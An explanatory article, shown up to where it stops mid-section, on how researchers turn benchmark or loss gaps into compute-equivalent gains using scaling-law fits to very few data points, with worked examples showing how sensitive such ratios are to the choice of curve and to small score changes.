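# Extrapolating from compute to AI performance with very few data points

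## Compute, performance and why the data points are so few

Neural networks tend to improve as their developers use more computation, and over wide ranges the improvement is regular enough for researchers to fit a curve to the results. They can then express the value of a new method as an amount of computation rather than a difference in score. For example, the old method might need four times as much computation to match the new one. Forecasters, AI companies and the drafters of AI laws all rely on such estimates. But the curve is often based on a handful of measurements, sometimes only two, and the estimate often requires extending it to more computation than any of them used.

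### Compute and the stages of training

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute is used once, to make a model, and inference compute is used each time the finished model answers. For a language model, both can be roughly estimated from the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words the model processes. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted about two operations per parameter to process one token, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took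 about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand-token answer from it takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

The inference compute per problem can rise by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) when a model writes ten thousand tokens of working before it answers, or attempts the same problem a hundred times. The limit on this compute also matters for measurement. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the cap on how much compute an AI agent may use changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

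Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. (Jared Kaplan also led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic.) Reinforcement learning on reasoning rewards long chains of written reasoning that end in a correct answer. Models trained this way, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, are called reasoning models.

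For years the second stage used only a small share of training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90–99% of all training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Since then, reasoning training and the generation of synthetic training data have taken larger shares, which rules on compute often don't count. As a result, a figure for "training compute" is now ambiguous unless it specifies what it includes. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that when Anthropic disclosed an upper limit for most of its 2026 models, it took a further post on social media to establish that the limit covered reinforcement learning.

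### Loss and benchmark scores

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over a long text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which undoes the logarithm (the same model has a perplexity of 2), and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two as equivalent. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The irreducible loss is the level that a fitted loss curve approaches as compute grows without limit.

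A benchmark score is usually the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. It is closer to what people care about, and it cannot exceed 100%.

Pretraining loss and capability test scores can lead to very different comparisons of the same models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a news report on Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but a much lower index score, 137 against 149. The exact gaps deserve some caution because the test configurations differed, but their direction is explained by the fact that pretraining loss does not reflect anything that reinforcement learning adds. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*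 (2026) draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's own loss figures, which barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Researchers who convert performance into compute can therefore get very different answers about the same pair of models, depending on which measure they choose.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

On an ordinary axis running up to 10²⁵ FLOP, every model below 10²³ FLOP would sit in the leftmost hundredth of the chart. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal multiples span equal distances. The step from 10²² to 10²³ is as long as the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴, although the second adds ten times as many operations.

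Suppose that benchmark scores on such a chart fall on a straight line:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. To gain g points, the logarithm of compute has to rise by g/b, so compute has to grow by a factor of 10^(g/b), whatever the starting level. If b is 10, gaining five points takes about 3.2 times as much compute, the next five take another factor of 3.2, and gaining twenty takes 100 times as much. Each equal gain multiplies compute by the same factor, so the number of operations required grows exponentially with the score. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that these charts make systems look better than they should, because a line that seems to show steady progress describes steeply diminishing returns. A score with a ceiling of 100% also cannot follow a straight line indefinitely. Over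 a wide enough range of compute it traces an S-shaped curve, which looks straight only in the middle, from about 20% to 80%.

### Scaling laws

The idea that loss follows a simple formula in compute became prominent in language modelling with Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, across eight orders of magnitude. Their formula had no floor, though they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and added a constant for the unpredictability of text itself. They also overturned the earlier practical advice. Given ten times the compute, the 2020 formula recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text;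 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The earlier experiments had used one training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to, and most of the models had been very small. Chinchilla was the test of the new advice. It used the same compute as DeepMind's older Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) lists several other studies that adopted the constant, and the usual form is now:

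loss = floor + A × compute^(−α)

The floor is the irreducible loss, A sets the height of the curve above it, and α sets how fast the excess loss shrinks as compute grows. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) derives that halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05 and no floor, that is 2²⁰, or about a million times as much. With an exponent of 0.15, it would be about a hundred times as much.

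This curve is straight only if both axes are logarithmic and the researcher has subtracted the floor from the loss. Multiplying compute by a given factor then always cuts the loss above the floor by the same percentage, whereas on the straight line for benchmark scores it added the same number of points. The researcher therefore has to estimate the floor before drawing the chart, and nobody can observe the floor directly.

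### Why there are so few points

Few projects can train four hundred models, because each data point requires a training run. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that it is typically feasible to train the largest models only once. Laboratories get around this with scaling ladders, which are sets of models trained by one recipe at increasing sizes. The small models in a ladder are cheap to train, but there are few large ones, and the interesting questions are about the large ones.

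Outsiders have less data because companies publish benchmark scores freely but rarely publish compute figures. Forethought points out that OpenAI's charts of o1's performance left the numbers off the compute axis. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, had to leave out many of the best models of the time, including o1, because no compute estimates were available for them. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons and that disclosing them has a downside. He nevertheless disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that outsiders had generally guessed too high.

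The points on a scaling curve must also come from models made by the same recipe, but developers keep changing the recipe, with new data, a new architecture or more reinforcement learning. They also train many small models on far more text than is optimal for the training compute, because small models need less compute to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains this practice, which leaves such models with a higher loss than the same training compute could have achieved. After a researcher excludes every model that differs in some important way, a family may have three to five models left.

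Even when a lab discloses an unusual amount of data, it may support only limited conclusions about compute. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined line segments to the series and found loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. The steep segment covers less than a year of releases. The chart also plots loss against release date, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from extra compute.

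### Fitting a line to almost nothing

A residual is the difference between a measurement and the fitted curve's value at the same compute. Large residuals mean the measurements are scattered or the curve has the wrong shape. Residuals are more informative when the fit has more degrees of freedom, which is the number of measurements minus the number of quantities the fit had to determine. A straight line has two such quantities, its height and its slope, so five points leave three degrees of freedom and three points leave one. Dividing the sum of the squared residuals by the degrees of freedom gives an estimate of the scatter around the line.

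A line fitted to two points leaves no degrees of freedom. If x is the logarithm of compute and y is the score, the slope is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), and either point then fixes the line's height. The line passes exactly through both points whatever the scores are, so the perfect fit carries no information about the models. Both residuals are zero, and the estimate of scatter is zero divided by zero. For example, if one model scores 40% at 10²² FLOP and a larger one scores 50% at 10²³, the line rises ten points per tenfold increase in compute and predicts 70% at 10²⁵. If a slightly different set of questions had given the larger model 47%, the fit would still have been perfect, but the prediction would have been 61%.

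A more flexible curve does not solve the problem. The scaling law with a floor has three parameters, so it passes exactly through any three points evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, as long as loss falls each time and the second drop is smaller than the first. With many points, the residuals become useful. Zhao and Ren recommend checking them for trends, which can reveal a changing slope before anyone commits a large budget. Hoffmann and colleagues could see that their formula fitted runs below 10²¹ FLOP worse than larger ones, which nobody could see with only four models.

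How the researcher uses the curve matters as much as the number of points. Interpolation estimates performance between measurements, where data on both sides limits the error. Extrapolation estimates it beyond them, where the effect of an error in the slope grows with every further order of magnitude. In the example above, an error of three points per tenfold increase in compute became nine points at 10²⁵. Extrapolation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, because slopes differ from one regime to another.

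This difficulty remains even when data is abundant. In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues measured the best model size at nine compute budgets spanning a factor of 500, then projected the trend to Gopher's budget, about 190 times the largest of the nine. They also estimated the trend in two other ways. The three methods gave similar exponents for model size (0.50, 0.49 and 0.46), but the third put the best model for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, while the prediction they acted on was 70 billion, a quarter of Gopher's size.

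### Who uses compute ratios

A compute ratio is the factor by which one method's compute must grow to match another's performance. For training compute, this ratio is usually called the compute-equivalent gain.

Forecasters use these ratios to separate progress due to better methods from progress due to bigger budgets. In a typical example from Forethought's discussion of o3, the most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1 on a set of puzzles. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold each year, and compute was getting about 1.4 times cheaper each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given performance roughly fourfold a year, so a thousandfold difference in cost would take about five years to disappear. The threefold figure is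 itself a compute ratio, and the forecast depends on its accuracy.

Laboratories use these extrapolations to choose between methods. Suppose a new architecture matches the old one's performance with half the compute across a series of small models of increasing size. If that ratio holds at full size, switching to the new architecture is worth as much as doubling the compute budget of the final run. The laboratory has to choose an architecture before it can check this, so the comparison's value depends entirely on the ratio holding.

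Compute ratios also matter for legal thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how the EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while the United States' AI Diffusion Framework used a threshold of 10²⁶. If a new method has a compute ratio of ten, a developer can use 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that used to take 10²⁶, and the new model falls below the higher threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss some highly capable models. Anthropic had earlier called that figure a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

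## How a performance gap becomes a compute ratio

A five-point gain on one benchmark may be a much bigger advance than a five-point gain on another, and neither compares easily with a fall in loss. Compute ratios put such gains in a common unit, the extra training compute that would have produced them. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced one such ratio, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), to compare techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or having it answer many times and choosing one answer. They took the scores from other researchers' papers instead of running their own experiments, and those papers often covered only two or three sizes of baseline model.

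### The definition

Suppose that a model with the improvement used training compute C and scores p*. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a curve f to the scores of baseline models of several sizes, so that f gives a score for any amount of training compute.
2. Read the curve backwards from p* to find C′, the training compute at which the baseline would reach that score. In symbols, C′ = f⁻¹(p*).
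3. Divide C′ by C, the compute that the improved model actually used.

CEG = f⁻¹(p*) / C

The definition assumes that every model performs as well as its compute allows, since otherwise part of the ratio reflects inefficient training of the baseline. It also gives the gain at only one value of C. The gain may differ at other values, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function of compute rather than a single number.

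Laboratories use the same formula to make decisions. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, calls the ratio "efficiency gain" and computes it from loss on a set of private tests, using a scaling law with a floor as the curve. C can also measure training time instead of operations. Microsoft AI compared two ways of arranging "expert" layers, in which only a small part of the layer works on each token. Putting expert layers throughout the network, with one expert shared by all tokens, had an efficiency gain of 1.03 over the company's own layout when C counted operations, but 0.82 when C counted training time, because the design ran less efficiently on the company's hardware. Microsoft AI therefore kept its own layout.

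### From points to orders of magnitude

The formula becomes simple when the baseline curve is a log-linear fit, f(C) = a + b × log₁₀(C), with a slope of b points per order of magnitude. On such a line, gaining g points takes 10^(g/b) times as much compute from any starting level, so

CEG = 10^(gap/b), where gap = p* − f(C)

The gap is the difference between the improved model's score and the score the fitted line predicts at the same compute. Even if a baseline model has exactly that compute, its measured score affects the gap only by influencing the fitted line.

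Since the slope b is in the exponent, an error in b scales the logarithm of the ratio. Halving the slope, for example, squares the ratio. The same error therefore distorts large ratios far more than small ones. If a researcher underestimates the slope by 10%, a true ratio of 2 comes out as 2.16, but a true ratio of 200 comes out as about 360.

### A worked example

Suppose a baseline method scores 40%, 50% and 58% at 1, 10 and 100 units of training compute, and a new method scores 70% at 10 units. The size of the unit doesn't matter, because it cancels when we divide one amount of compute by another.

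The least-squares line through the baseline scores rises 9 points per order of magnitude of compute and passes through 49.3% at 10 units. The gap between that and 70% is 20.7 points, so the compute ratio is 10^(20.7/9), or about 200. The line therefore reaches 70% at about 2,000 units, twenty times the compute of the largest baseline model.

Suppose the largest baseline model had scored two points lower or higher, and nothing else had changed. On a 500-question benchmark, two points is ten questions.

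| Top baseline score | Slope (points per order of magnitude) | Line at 10 units | Gap | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 8 | 48.7% | 21.3 | about 460 |
| 58% | 9 | 49.3% | 20.7 | about 200 |
| 60% | 10 | 50.0% | 20.0 | 100 |

Changing ten answers from a model that doesn't use the new method is enough to halve the estimate or more than double it. A two-point change in the new method's own score would matter less, giving a ratio of about 120 or 330. The middle baseline score matters least. With three evenly spaced points, the slope depends only on the two ends, so moving the middle score by two points shifts the whole line by two thirds of a point and changes the ratio to about 170 or 235. Each of these results comes from changing a single score. With one degree of freedom, a confidence interval for the ratio would be much wider.

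### Measuring from a line or from the points

Measuring the gap from the fitted line means that the baseline's own models need not have a gain of exactly one, as Microsoft AI notes under one of its charts. In the example, the baseline's middle model sits 0.7 points above the line, so it has a "gain" of 1.19 over its own method. The other two have gains of 0.92. These deviations from one are trivial next to a ratio of 200, but they matter for the many real improvements that are worth only a few percent.

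*LeRoPE* (2026) measured an improvement of that size. It is a study of a small change in how a language model keeps track of the positions of words. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, with and without the change, and fitted a scaling law with a floor to the baseline's losses. For such a curve, the definition gives

CEG = ((f(C) − floor) / (L* − floor))^(1/α)

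where L* is the loss of the improved model. The fitted α was 0.0574, which makes the exponent about 17, so even a 0.25% cut in the loss above the floor is worth over 4% more compute. At the largest size the fit gave a gain of 1.031. But the five points could not pin down the floor. Moving it from the best value of 0.641 down to 0.3 turned the gain at the largest size into 0.982, as if the new method were worse, although it had the lower loss at every size. The curve with that floor still looked like a good fit. It missed the baseline's points by only a few thousandths, but the improvement itself was only 0.003 to 0.010.

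One way to avoid this is to drop the fitted curve. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a comparison of training algorithms, joins neighbouring baseline measurements with straight segments and reads the matching compute off them. The segments pass through every baseline point, so the baseline has a gain of exactly one wherever there is a measurement. *LeRoPE* adopted the method with a logarithmic compute axis. A loss curve lies below the straight segment joining any two of its points, so compute read off the segment is too high. When neighbouring budgets differ tenfold, this error is severe on a linear axis but much smaller on a logarithmic one. On the logarithmic axis, the segments and the fitted curve agreed to within 0.009 at every size.

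If the new method beats every baseline model, no segment reaches its score. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), another comparison of training algorithms, and *LeRoPE* both handle this case by extending the line through the two closest points. If the baseline curve keeps flattening, the extended line lies above it and the ratio comes out too low. The estimate is therefore cautious on average, but it depends on only two measurements. In the worked example, the last segment rises 8 points between 10 and 100 units and would reach 70% at about 3,200 units, for a ratio of about 320. With a top baseline score of 56%, the ratio would be about 2,200, and with 60% it would be 100. The least-squares line was less sensitive because its slope was fitted over two orders of magnitude of compute rather than one.

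### A bound that needs no curve

Davidson and colleagues avoid curves altogether where they can. They look for a pair of models from the same family in which a smaller model with the improvement outscores a larger one without it. If the larger model took 26 times as much training compute, the gain must be above 26. One of their cases is almost exactly this. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second model picked the most promising one. This system beat a GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters that answered once, and the larger model had used about 26 times the training compute. (The extra attempts and the checking made each answer about 200 times as expensive, which a ratio of training compute does not count.)

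The argument assumes only that baseline performance improves with compute. In the worked example, the new method scored 70% with 10 units and the baseline scored 58% with 100. The baseline would therefore need more than 100 units to reach 70%, so the ratio is above 10. Raising the estimate from 10 to 200 requires the further assumption that the baseline's trend line continues.

If the improved model falls just short of a baseline model with nine times its compute, the comparison gives an upper bound, because the gain must be below nine. When a larger baseline model beats the improved model and a smaller one loses to it, the two comparisons bracket the ratio, and a fitted curve only has to interpolate between them. The largest baseline model anyone has trained limits the lower bound, which cannot exceed 10 in the example, however good the new method is.

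Davidson and colleagues' written procedure allows a fitted curve only when there are baseline scores at three or more scales and a simple curve fits them well. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so at least three are needed to reveal a poor fit. They sometimes used two anyway. In one case, they estimated the benefit of having people mark each step of a mathematical solution, rather than only the final answer, to train the models that check solutions. This method raised accuracy from 52% to about 60%. A larger model with about 200 times the pretraining compute reached 72% without it. The eight-point gain is two fifths of the twenty-point difference, so the ratio is 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the larger model had scored 70%, the ratio would have been about 10, and at 74% it would have been about 7. Using only two points did little harm here because the improved score lay between them.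 They used another two-point line to extrapolate from an agent's lead to a ratio of about 400, which they called very uncertain.

### The Minerva estimates

Minerva shows how much a bound and a fit can differ. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made Minerva by further training Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They also tested majority voting, where the model solves each problem many times and submits its most common answer. All three PaLM models had been trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size, and the largest had used about 67 times as much as the smallest.

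Davidson and colleagues calculated bounds for the extra training and then fitted a log-linear curve to the PaLM scores on each of four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | PaLM 8B, 62B, 540B | Bound, extra training | Fit, extra training | Fit, with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 4.1%, 33.0%, 56.5% | below 9 | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) | 22.0%, 39.1%, 58.7% | below 9 | 5 | 12 |
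| OCWCourses (university problems) | 1.5%, 5.9%, 7.1% | above 67 | 67 | 2,400 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1.5%, 4.4%, 8.8% | above 67 | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |

On GSM8k, Minerva 62B scored 52.4%, between PaLM 62B's 33.0% and the largest PaLM's 56.5%. The fitted line only interpolates between two measurements here, and its estimate agrees with the bound. On OCWCourses, Minerva 8B scored 7.7%, barely above the largest PaLM, so the line extends only slightly beyond the data and its estimate again agrees with the bound.

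On MATH, the same small Minerva scored 14.1%, well above PaLM's best score. The bound is still 67, because there was no larger PaLM to compare, but the fitted ratio is 1,700. With majority voting, Minerva 8B scored 25.4%, and the ratio rose to 1.2 million. On the fitted line, PaLM would need about 18,000 times the training compute of its largest version to match that score. The line is fitted to data covering less than two orders of magnitude of compute, then extended by more than four. Davidson and colleagues wrote that some of these estimates "seem implausibly high" and suspected that a log-linear curve did not describe how the scores grow. PaLM's MATH scores were all below 10%, at the bottom of the range, where an S-shaped curve is still nearly flat. A line fitted there misses any later acceleration and so overstates the compute PaLM would need.

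Even so, the paper's main summary table lists the gain with majority voting as above 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. Although presented as a lower bound, this figure is extrapolated from the fitted lines. No pair of PaLM models could have produced it, since the largest had only 67 times the compute of the smallest. The MATH scores alone establish a ratio above 67, which is already a large gain for extra training that used about a tenth as much compute as PaLM's pretraining.

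### A line through two model sizes

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Davidson and colleagues first used PaLM's results to estimate a compute gain of about 9 on GSM8k, where the prompt helped the 62-billion-parameter model more than making it almost nine times larger did. But the largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, which made scaling look less effective than it should have. They therefore made a second estimate from accuracy figures that Lanham and colleagues published in 2023 for a different family of models. They drew a line through the scores of the 52- and 175-billion-parameter models without chain of thought, and found where it reached the smaller model's score with chain of thought. They assumed that both models were trained on the same amount of text, because they lacked the training details.

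On seven of the eight benchmarks, the ratio was between 1.2 and 2. These are all interpolations, since the larger model is 3.4 times the size of the smaller. The ratios are much lower than the PaLM estimates. The researchers attribute the difference partly to better-trained models and partly to tasks that involve less mathematics.

The eighth benchmark, a set of algebra problems called Aqua, gave the lowest ratio, 0.05. Chain of thought improved scores on Aqua, by more than 10 points for the 175-billion-parameter model, but the ratio taken literally means that it made the model as bad as one a twentieth of its size. The ratio was this low because, without chain of thought, the 175-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 52-billion one. The line through their scores therefore sloped downwards and reached the higher score only at a smaller model size. Davidson and colleagues call the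 estimate meaningless. If the larger model had been better by the same margin, the slope would have changed sign and the same arithmetic would have given 20. If the two models had scored the same, the ratio would have been undefined.

### Flat baselines

The formula divides the gap by the slope, so a ratio can be large because the method is strong or because extra compute does little for the baseline. We can separate the two using Minerva's raw scores. The extra training added about the same number of points to the smallest model on both mathematics benchmarks, 12.6 on MATH and 12.1 on GSM8k. But a line through the PaLM scores rises only about 4 points per order of magnitude of compute on MATH, against about 29 on GSM8k. The same gain in points therefore equals three orders of magnitude of compute on MATH and less than half of one on GSM8k. Twelve points may well be harder to gain on MATH,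 but the ratio can't establish that, because most of the difference comes from how slowly PaLM was improving on MATH.

In the worked example, if the baseline still scored 49.3% at 10 units but gained only 4.5 points per order of magnitude, the new method's ratio would be about 40,000 instead of 200, even though the new method hadn't changed. As the slope approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and Davidson and colleagues warn that it becomes meaningless at that point. It is also meaningless for tasks that the baseline can't do at any size, including many agent tasks. The slope and the gap are therefore worth reporting alongside any large ratio, so that readers can see which of them produced it.

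A high ratio on a single benchmark is also weak evidence of general usefulness. More training compute tends to improve a model at many tasks, while a calculator improves it at arithmetic. Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on several benchmarks with about a twentieth of the training compute. It showed no significant improvement in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Its gain is therefore above 20 on those several benchmarks and about 1 in translation.

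### Selective reporting

This variation matters because researchers choose which benchmarks to publish. Davidson and colleagues describe two ways this can inflate the ratios. The inventors of a technique may prefer benchmarks on which it does well. They are also more likely to include larger baseline models, which are needed to calculate a ratio, when the comparison makes the technique look good. Both habits favour benchmarks on which the baseline was scaling badly, where the formula gives its highest values.

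For example, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, has an estimated gain above 3,900 on human ratings of its answers. Davidson and colleagues consider this figure too optimistic because the training aimed to improve those same ratings. The gain was above 130 on the three standard language benchmarks that improved most, and there was little or none on many others. The 3,900 is the product of two lower bounds, 30 for training on human demonstrations and 130 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Multiplying them assumes that the second gain would be just as large at a different scale. The researchers also suspect that combined improvements are usually worth less than the product of their separate gains.

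Their own procedure also adds some selection. For each benchmark, they generally kept the highest ratio among all qualifying pairs of models. This would be reasonable with exact scores, because the highest of several valid lower bounds is the most informative. But when scores are noisy, the highest ratio is also the most likely to have benefited from luck. And if the gain varies with size, the highest ratio comes from the size that suited the technique best.

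The researchers put little confidence in any single estimate, but they argue that the collection is informative and that improvements to finished models often raise performance as much as increasing pretraining compute by one or two orders of magnitude. Averaging over many techniques reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias that pushes most of the estimates in the same direction. To address that bias, the researchers recommend controlled experiments with models from one family, trained compute-optimally and tested on benchmarks chosen in advance.

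## Choosing the curve, and how different curves fit the same points

The ratio of about 200 in the worked example depends on a straight line, but other curves fit the three baseline scores just as closely. They separate only beyond the largest baseline model, which is where the conversion to compute takes place. Common curves differ in how many free parameters (numbers the fit must estimate) they have and in what they assume about untried amounts of compute.

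### Straight lines and sigmoids

A log-linear fit has two free parameters and assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. The line in the example reaches 100% at about 4.3 million units of compute and keeps rising, so the assumption must fail before that.

A sigmoid levels off at both ends:

score = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀(compute))))

L and U are the curve's lower and upper limits, a sets its position, and b sets its steepness. If the researcher fixes the limits at 0 and 100%, only a and b remain, so this sigmoid is no more flexible than the line. It is also just as easy to fit, because the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score p as a fraction, then follow a straight line. But this version assumes that a model trained with enough compute would answer every question correctly, which would be false for a benchmark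 with mistakes in its answer key.

The lower limit can matter too. Guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, so *Universal scaling law* (2026) fixes L at 25% for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and fits U. If the benchmark in the worked example were also a four-option test, raising L from 0 to 25% and keeping U at 100% would cut the ratio from about 250 to about 115. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) lets both limits differ from 0 and 100%, and one of its curves stays flat up to a certain amount of compute, then rises. This curve suits tasks that small models cannot do at all, but scores on the flat part reveal almost nothing about where the rise will begin.

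### Power laws with and without breaks

The power law with a floor, the usual choice for loss, also works for a benchmark's error rate, which is 100% minus the score. It has three free parameters and assumes that each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the error above the floor. The floor is the hardest of the three to estimate. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) explain that estimating it requires runs that combine a large model, a large dataset and long training, which are the most expensive. They fitted their own formula to 245 runs from the Chinchilla study, then refitted it to 200 random resamples of those runs. The middle 95% of the estimated floors ranged from 0.42 to 1.88.

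Measured accuracy often follows an S-shape as compute increases, but a power law applied directly to accuracy bends the same way everywhere. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) therefore applies the power law to the logarithm of accuracy, p, so that −ln(p) falls as a power of compute. This gives an S-shaped curve with only two free parameters.

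All these curves have one shape throughout. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly together. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

where y is the loss or error and C is compute. The constant a is the eventual limit, b sets the height, and c₀ is the slope of the first segment on logarithmic axes. The break lies at d, c₁ is the change of slope there, and f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break needs three more numbers, so a law with n breaks has 3 + 3n free parameters. It can represent an error that falls, rises for a while and falls again, which no single power law can. The researchers acknowledge that with enough segments it can fit any smooth curve.

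*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* uses a simpler two-regime formula with five free parameters, the sum of two power laws and a floor. The faster-falling term fades first and leaves the slower one, so the formula can represent improvement that slows down but not improvement that speeds up. The right formula can also depend on what is being scaled. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) reports a break in the curve when the amount of data grows, but an ordinary power law with a floor when the number of parameters grows.

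A broken law still assumes that no further break lies between the largest measured model and the target. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, studied this with small networks learning a puzzle on which they make no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. The researchers simulated the fitted law without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, and could still extrapolate past a break only when some of the fitted points lay close enough to it. Repeating the small runs would therefore not reveal a break far beyond them.

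### Seven curves through three points

The baseline in the worked example scored 40%, 50% and 58% at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. The table shows seven curves fitted to these scores and how each converts two possible scores of a new method trained with 10 units, the original 70% and a higher 90%. Each two-parameter curve is a least-squares line on the scale that makes it straight. The three-parameter curves pass exactly through all three points.

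| Curve | Free parameters | Largest miss (points) | Ratio at 70% | Ratio at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.7 | 200 | 33,000 |
| Sigmoid from 0 to 100% | 2 | 0.7 | 250 | 1.3 million |
| Power law in log accuracy | 2 | 0.4 | 400 | 20 million |
| Power law in error rate, no floor | 2 | 0.1 | 760 | 1.1 billion |
| Power law in error rate, with a floor | 3 | 0 | 1,300 | none |
| Sigmoid with a free upper limit | 3 | 0 | 27,000 | none |
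| Sigmoid with the upper limit set at 65% | 2 | 0.7 | none | none |

On a 500-question benchmark, 0.7 points is fewer than four questions, so every curve in the table describes the baseline well. At the three measured amounts of compute, the line and the 0-to-100% sigmoid differ by less than 0.03 points. They still roughly agree at 70%, but at 90% their ratios differ by a factor of about 40.

Both three-parameter curves fit the points perfectly but disagree by a factor of about 20 at 70%. The last sigmoid levels off at 65%, so it gives no ratio at 70%. If that curve were right, no amount of training compute would bring the baseline up to the new method.

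Estimating the upper limit from the three scores doesn't solve the problem, because a small change in one score can move the limit a lot. The scores imply a limit of about 72%. If the largest baseline model had scored 56% instead of 58%, the limit would have been about 62%, below the new method's 70%, so there would have been no ratio. If that model had scored 60%, the limit would have been 100% and the ratio about 120. The difference between 56% and 60% is twenty answers.

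The choice of curve matters much less within the range of the data. If the new method had scored 55%, all seven curves would have given a ratio between 3.4 and 4.3.

### Why the usual tests cannot choose

The most common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the curve accounts for. The baseline scores span 18 points and the line misses each by less than one point, so its R² is 0.996. The sigmoid that stops at 65% also has an R² of 0.996. Almost any rising curve does well on this measure when the scores rise steadily. A straight line would have an R² of 0.96 even if the baseline scored 40%, 50% and 55%, where the second gain is half the first.

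Statisticians often compare curves with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Its version for small samples is

AICc = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

where n is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of the squared residuals, and k is the number of estimated quantities, including the amount of scatter. A lower value is better. For a straight line k is 3, so with four points the last term divides by zero and the criterion is undefined. With three points the term is −24, and the intended penalty becomes a reward.

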